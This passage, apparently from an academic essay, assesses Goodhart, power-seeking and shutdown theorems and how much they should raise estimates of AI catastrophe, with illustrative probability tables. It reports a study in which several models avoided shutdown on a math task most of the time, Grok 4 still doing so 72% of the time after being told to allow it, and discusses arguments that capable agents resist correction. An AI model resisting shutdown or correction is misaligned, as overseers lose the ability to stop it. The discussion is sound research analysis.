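Splitting the problem works only if its parts are independent. How much a proxy's error matters depends on what the system can change, as with the coding agent that runs the energy grid, so an answer about errors alone may not hold for the whole problem.

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model meeting all the conditions might be far too complex to solve, since each condition seems to make a model more complicated. The alternative is to experiment, which might mean building ever more powerful AI. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

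This is a reasonable worry, but their requirement that experts be able to find near-optimal strategies is stricter than it needs to be. Mathematicians can often prove a limit on how well any strategy could do without finding the best one. Marklund and colleagues, for example, bound the expected V of a perfect maximizer without working out what it would do. Their bound has other weaknesses, but it is rigorous and applies to environments that nobody could solve.

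## How much should the theorems change an estimate of AI catastrophe?

Some researchers already draw practical conclusions from Goodhart theorems. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues argue that developers need to limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI systems, because people could otherwise lose control of them irreversibly. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No trained model exactly satisfies its training objective. Networks can't represent every function, data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best parameters.
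2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developer wants, so some error is inevitable.
3. Theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka suggest that the outcome depends mainly on whether the error or true utility has the heavier tail. If the error does, further optimization eventually lowers true utility.
4. The error can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so it probably does have the heavier tail.
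5. Nobody can write down true utility, so nobody can work out in advance where optimization starts to do harm.
6. Capable agents will tend to preserve themselves and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

They conclude that developers should stop optimization early or restrict what their models can represent.

The theorems support only part of the third step. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions. In general, the tails alone don't determine the result, because it also depends on which errors occur with which outcomes. Even where further optimization lowers V, V may never fall below the baseline.

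Optimization in the theorems also differs from training one model for longer. Maier and colleagues consider the distribution of models that a training procedure would produce, then condition on the top fraction α by proxy score. Read literally, this means training many models and keeping the best, so reaching the top one in a million would take about a million training runs. Training one model for longer changes the distribution itself.

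The fourth step is mistaken because large errors aren't necessarily heavy-tailed. Suppose a proxy ignores 1,000 features, each of which independently adds or subtracts 1 point of error. The total error has a standard deviation of about 32, but its distribution is close to normal, so its tails are light. Maier and colleagues also use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about trade-offs, which is better but requires diminishing returns and features that can fall very low.

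The conclusion is also hard to apply, because if nobody can locate the point where optimization becomes harmful, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit falls short of it. I think the argument works best as a case for precaution, meaning that when a mistake would be irreversible, the people who want to keep optimizing should have to show that it's safe. That position is reasonable, but it depends on the sixth step, for which Maier and colleagues cite a different family of theorems.

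### Theorems about power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Their environments have finitely many states, each with a reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy. They define "most" by taking any reward function, considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and counting how many of the resulting reward functions make each action optimal.

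Suppose an agent can either shut down or settle permanently in one of three rooms, and the four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown is the best outcome in 6 of the 24 possible orders. With 99 rooms, it is best in 1 of every 100 orders. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, one of their examples, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few resemble the game's real score.

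"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state with a free choice between two places to stay has a power of 2/3. More options generally mean more power, but the action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's environments, the probability that this action is optimal is only 1/3.

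Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, since trained policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that designers try to choose good rewards, so some reassignments are much more likely than others.

Turner has changed his emphasis several times. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an early follow-up, he conceded that one of his results was "a bit tautological" and softened his claims. He was bolder in his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022), where he extended the theorems beyond optimal agents and suggested that, since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". He later warned that the focus on optimal policies was misleading, because reward shapes a network during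 training but needn't be what the trained network pursues. He came to regard thousands of hours of his work on these theorems as misdirected, though he still thought the later, more general results were informative.

The case for catastrophe requires agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't establish this. A tendency to keep options open is much weaker than a willingness to disempower humanity. Similarly, money helps with many goals, but it doesn't follow that most people would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

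Thorstad also questions whether counting states predicts behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. With three rooms and 97 Dreamland states, 97% of reassignments make Dreamland optimal. Either developers could neutralize an agent just by adding such states, or a sensible agent would treat them all alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

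His last objection is about training. Suppose someone would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If we swap how much they value each, we get someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out like the second. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), makes the related point that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers' choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgment.

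The best reply to the Dreamland example is to count only outcomes that the agent's goal distinguishes. An agent with a goal about the outside world would treat all sheep-counting as one outcome but distinguish among the many things it could do while running. For most such goals, staying on would then still be better than shutdown. The theorems also refute the idea that a machine would avoid shutdown only if someone gave it a human-like survival instinct. Neither point answers the objection about training, because the theorems don't describe which goals training produces.

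### Theorems about shutdown

An obvious objection to the argument for catastrophe is that people could switch off a misbehaving system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines two theorems that suggest this may be difficult and finds that both need substantial further assumptions.

The first, by Elliott Thornley, concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, stop people from pressing it, or leave it alone. If the agent's preferences and planning meet six conditions, it stops people from pressing the button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed to what it expects if the button is pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

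Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may still shut down when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

The second theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an agent learns a reward function that produces optimal behaviour in the situations it met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. For any function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that makes shutdown suboptimal, if the agent is patient enough. So at most half of the functions favour shutdown, and the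 share shrinks as the number of such states grows.

The assumption of equal likelihood is very strong. Thorstad's example is an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake. On this assumption, its training would not affect whether it steals the new snake. Trained networks don't generalize perfectly, but they do much better than that.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated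 shutdown avoidance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Schlatter and colleagues' task involved no serious harm, so their results are weak evidence of what a system would do when the stakes were high.

A defender of the shutdown theorems can reply that a shutdown request only matters to an agent whose goals give weight to what people want, and an agent trained on a flawed reward may not have such goals. If it cares only about a proxy, it may learn from the request only that people are about to stop it. Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument, but says defenders need to show that agents will care so little about people's wishes. He also grants that training may include too few shutdown requests, which is a more plausible reason for concern than the assumption that all compatible reward functions are equally likely.

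Taking a theorem too seriously can lead developers to make AI systems less useful. To prevent resistance to shutdown, Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad points out that such an agent chooses randomly between a short game and a long one, even if it could collect far more coins in the long one. Limiting optimization would also sacrifice useful capabilities, which may be worthwhile, but only if the danger is real.

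### Which lessons carry over?

All three families of theorems use an assumption of ignorance instead of a model of training. Turner and colleagues count all reassignments of rewards equally, Krakovna and Kramár treat all compatible reward functions as equally likely, and the independent-error theorems assume the error is unrelated to true utility. These assumptions make proofs possible, but knowing little about how training works doesn't justify assuming that it is random.

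This also limits what researchers can gain by combining the families of theorems. Maier and colleagues use Goodhart theorems to argue that a system's goals will be wrong, and power-seeking theorems to argue that the system will defend those goals. Both arguments depend on what training actually produces, so adding the second doesn't supply what the first is missing.

One of Thorstad's points applies less well here. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crude misreadings of their instructions. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But Corollary 1 concerns only how likely a system is to produce each output, not what it understands. A model's description of good behaviour is also weak evidence about what it would do after heavy optimization for a flawed reward.

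### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone estimates the chance of catastrophe by this route as the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Factor | Probability |
|---|---|
| The proxy's error has a harmful form | 0.5 |
| Training reaches the harmful cases before anyone corrects the proxy | 0.2 |
| The proxy then fails | 0.6 |
| True utility ends below the baseline | 0.3 |
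| The harm is vast and irreversible | 0.1 |

The product is 0.18%. Goodhart theorems are mainly relevant to the third factor, which covers the step where optimization separates the proxy from the goal. If a theorem raised that factor from 0.6 to 1 and the others stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 0.3%.

A theorem that raises only the third factor can multiply the estimate by at most 1/p, where p is that factor's prior value. If R is the product of the other four factors, the estimate starts at pR and can't exceed R.

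| Prior value of the third factor | Estimate before | Estimate after | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.3% | 3.3 times |
| 0.6 | 0.18% | 0.3% | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.27% | 0.3% | 1.1 times |
| 0.99 | 0.297% | 0.3% | 1.01 times |

The theorems should barely change the estimate of someone who already thinks that strong optimization breaks flawed proxies, even if that person is a pessimist. If a pessimist's factors are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the estimate is 49%, and raising the third factor, which the theorem addresses, to 1 takes it to 52%. The pessimist and the more optimistic person disagree enormously about the overall estimate, but hardly at all about that factor.

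Even these increases are on the high side, because they assume that the theorem certainly applies. If there is only a 10% chance that it applies, and the third factor is 0.6 if it doesn't, the factor rises only to 0.64 and the estimate to 0.19%.

They also assume that the other factors stay the same, which can conflict with a theorem's own assumptions. Theorem 5 would raise the third factor, but it assumes independence. Under independence, conditioning can't take V below the baseline, so the fourth factor is zero. Someone who became certain that Theorem 5 exactly described a system should therefore lower their estimate for this route to zero.

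A theorem about a different factor could have a larger effect. If Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of trade-offs described a real system well enough to raise the fourth factor from 0.3 to 1, the original estimate would rise to 0.6%. The fifth factor is the smallest, so it could rise by the largest multiple, but Goodhart theorems hardly address whether harm would be irreversible.

### Measurement, and reasons for reassurance

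A theorem could matter more by prompting developers to measure the first factor, the probability that the error has a harmful form. Suppose a test flags 80% of harmful proxies and 20% of harmless ones. If it flags the proxy, the first factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the estimate rises from 0.18% to 0.29%. If it doesn't, the factor falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 0.07%.

These two results average out to the original 0.18%, so the test reduces risk only if developers act on it. If they replaced every flagged proxy with a harmless one, only the harmful proxies that the test missed would remain, and the risk would fall fivefold, to 0.036%. By comparison, a proof that raised the third factor to 1 would increase the estimate by at most two thirds.

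All of this depends on testing for the right thing. A test that only looked for heavy tails would miss the harmful proxy in the three-output example, because that proxy's errors are small. The test could even do harm if finding no heavy tails encouraged developers to optimize harder. Doubling the second factor from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the estimate to 0.36%.

Reassuring theorems could change the estimate more than alarming ones, because a probability of 0.5 can at most double but can fall by any factor. Suppose developers had strong evidence that a proxy's errors were both independent of true utility and light-tailed enough for Theorem 4, including among the outputs that training would favour. If that evidence lowered the first factor from 0.5 to 0.05, the estimate would fall tenfold, to 0.018%. Evidence about the tails alone wouldn't justify that reduction.

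Laidlaw and colleagues' bound doesn't need independence, so it may offer more practical reassurance. It can rule out results worse than the baseline for a policy that stays close enough to its base policy. But developers would have to calculate the bound from a sample of ordinary outputs. If one output in a billion were disastrous, their sample would probably not include one, and their estimate of the bound could be badly wrong.
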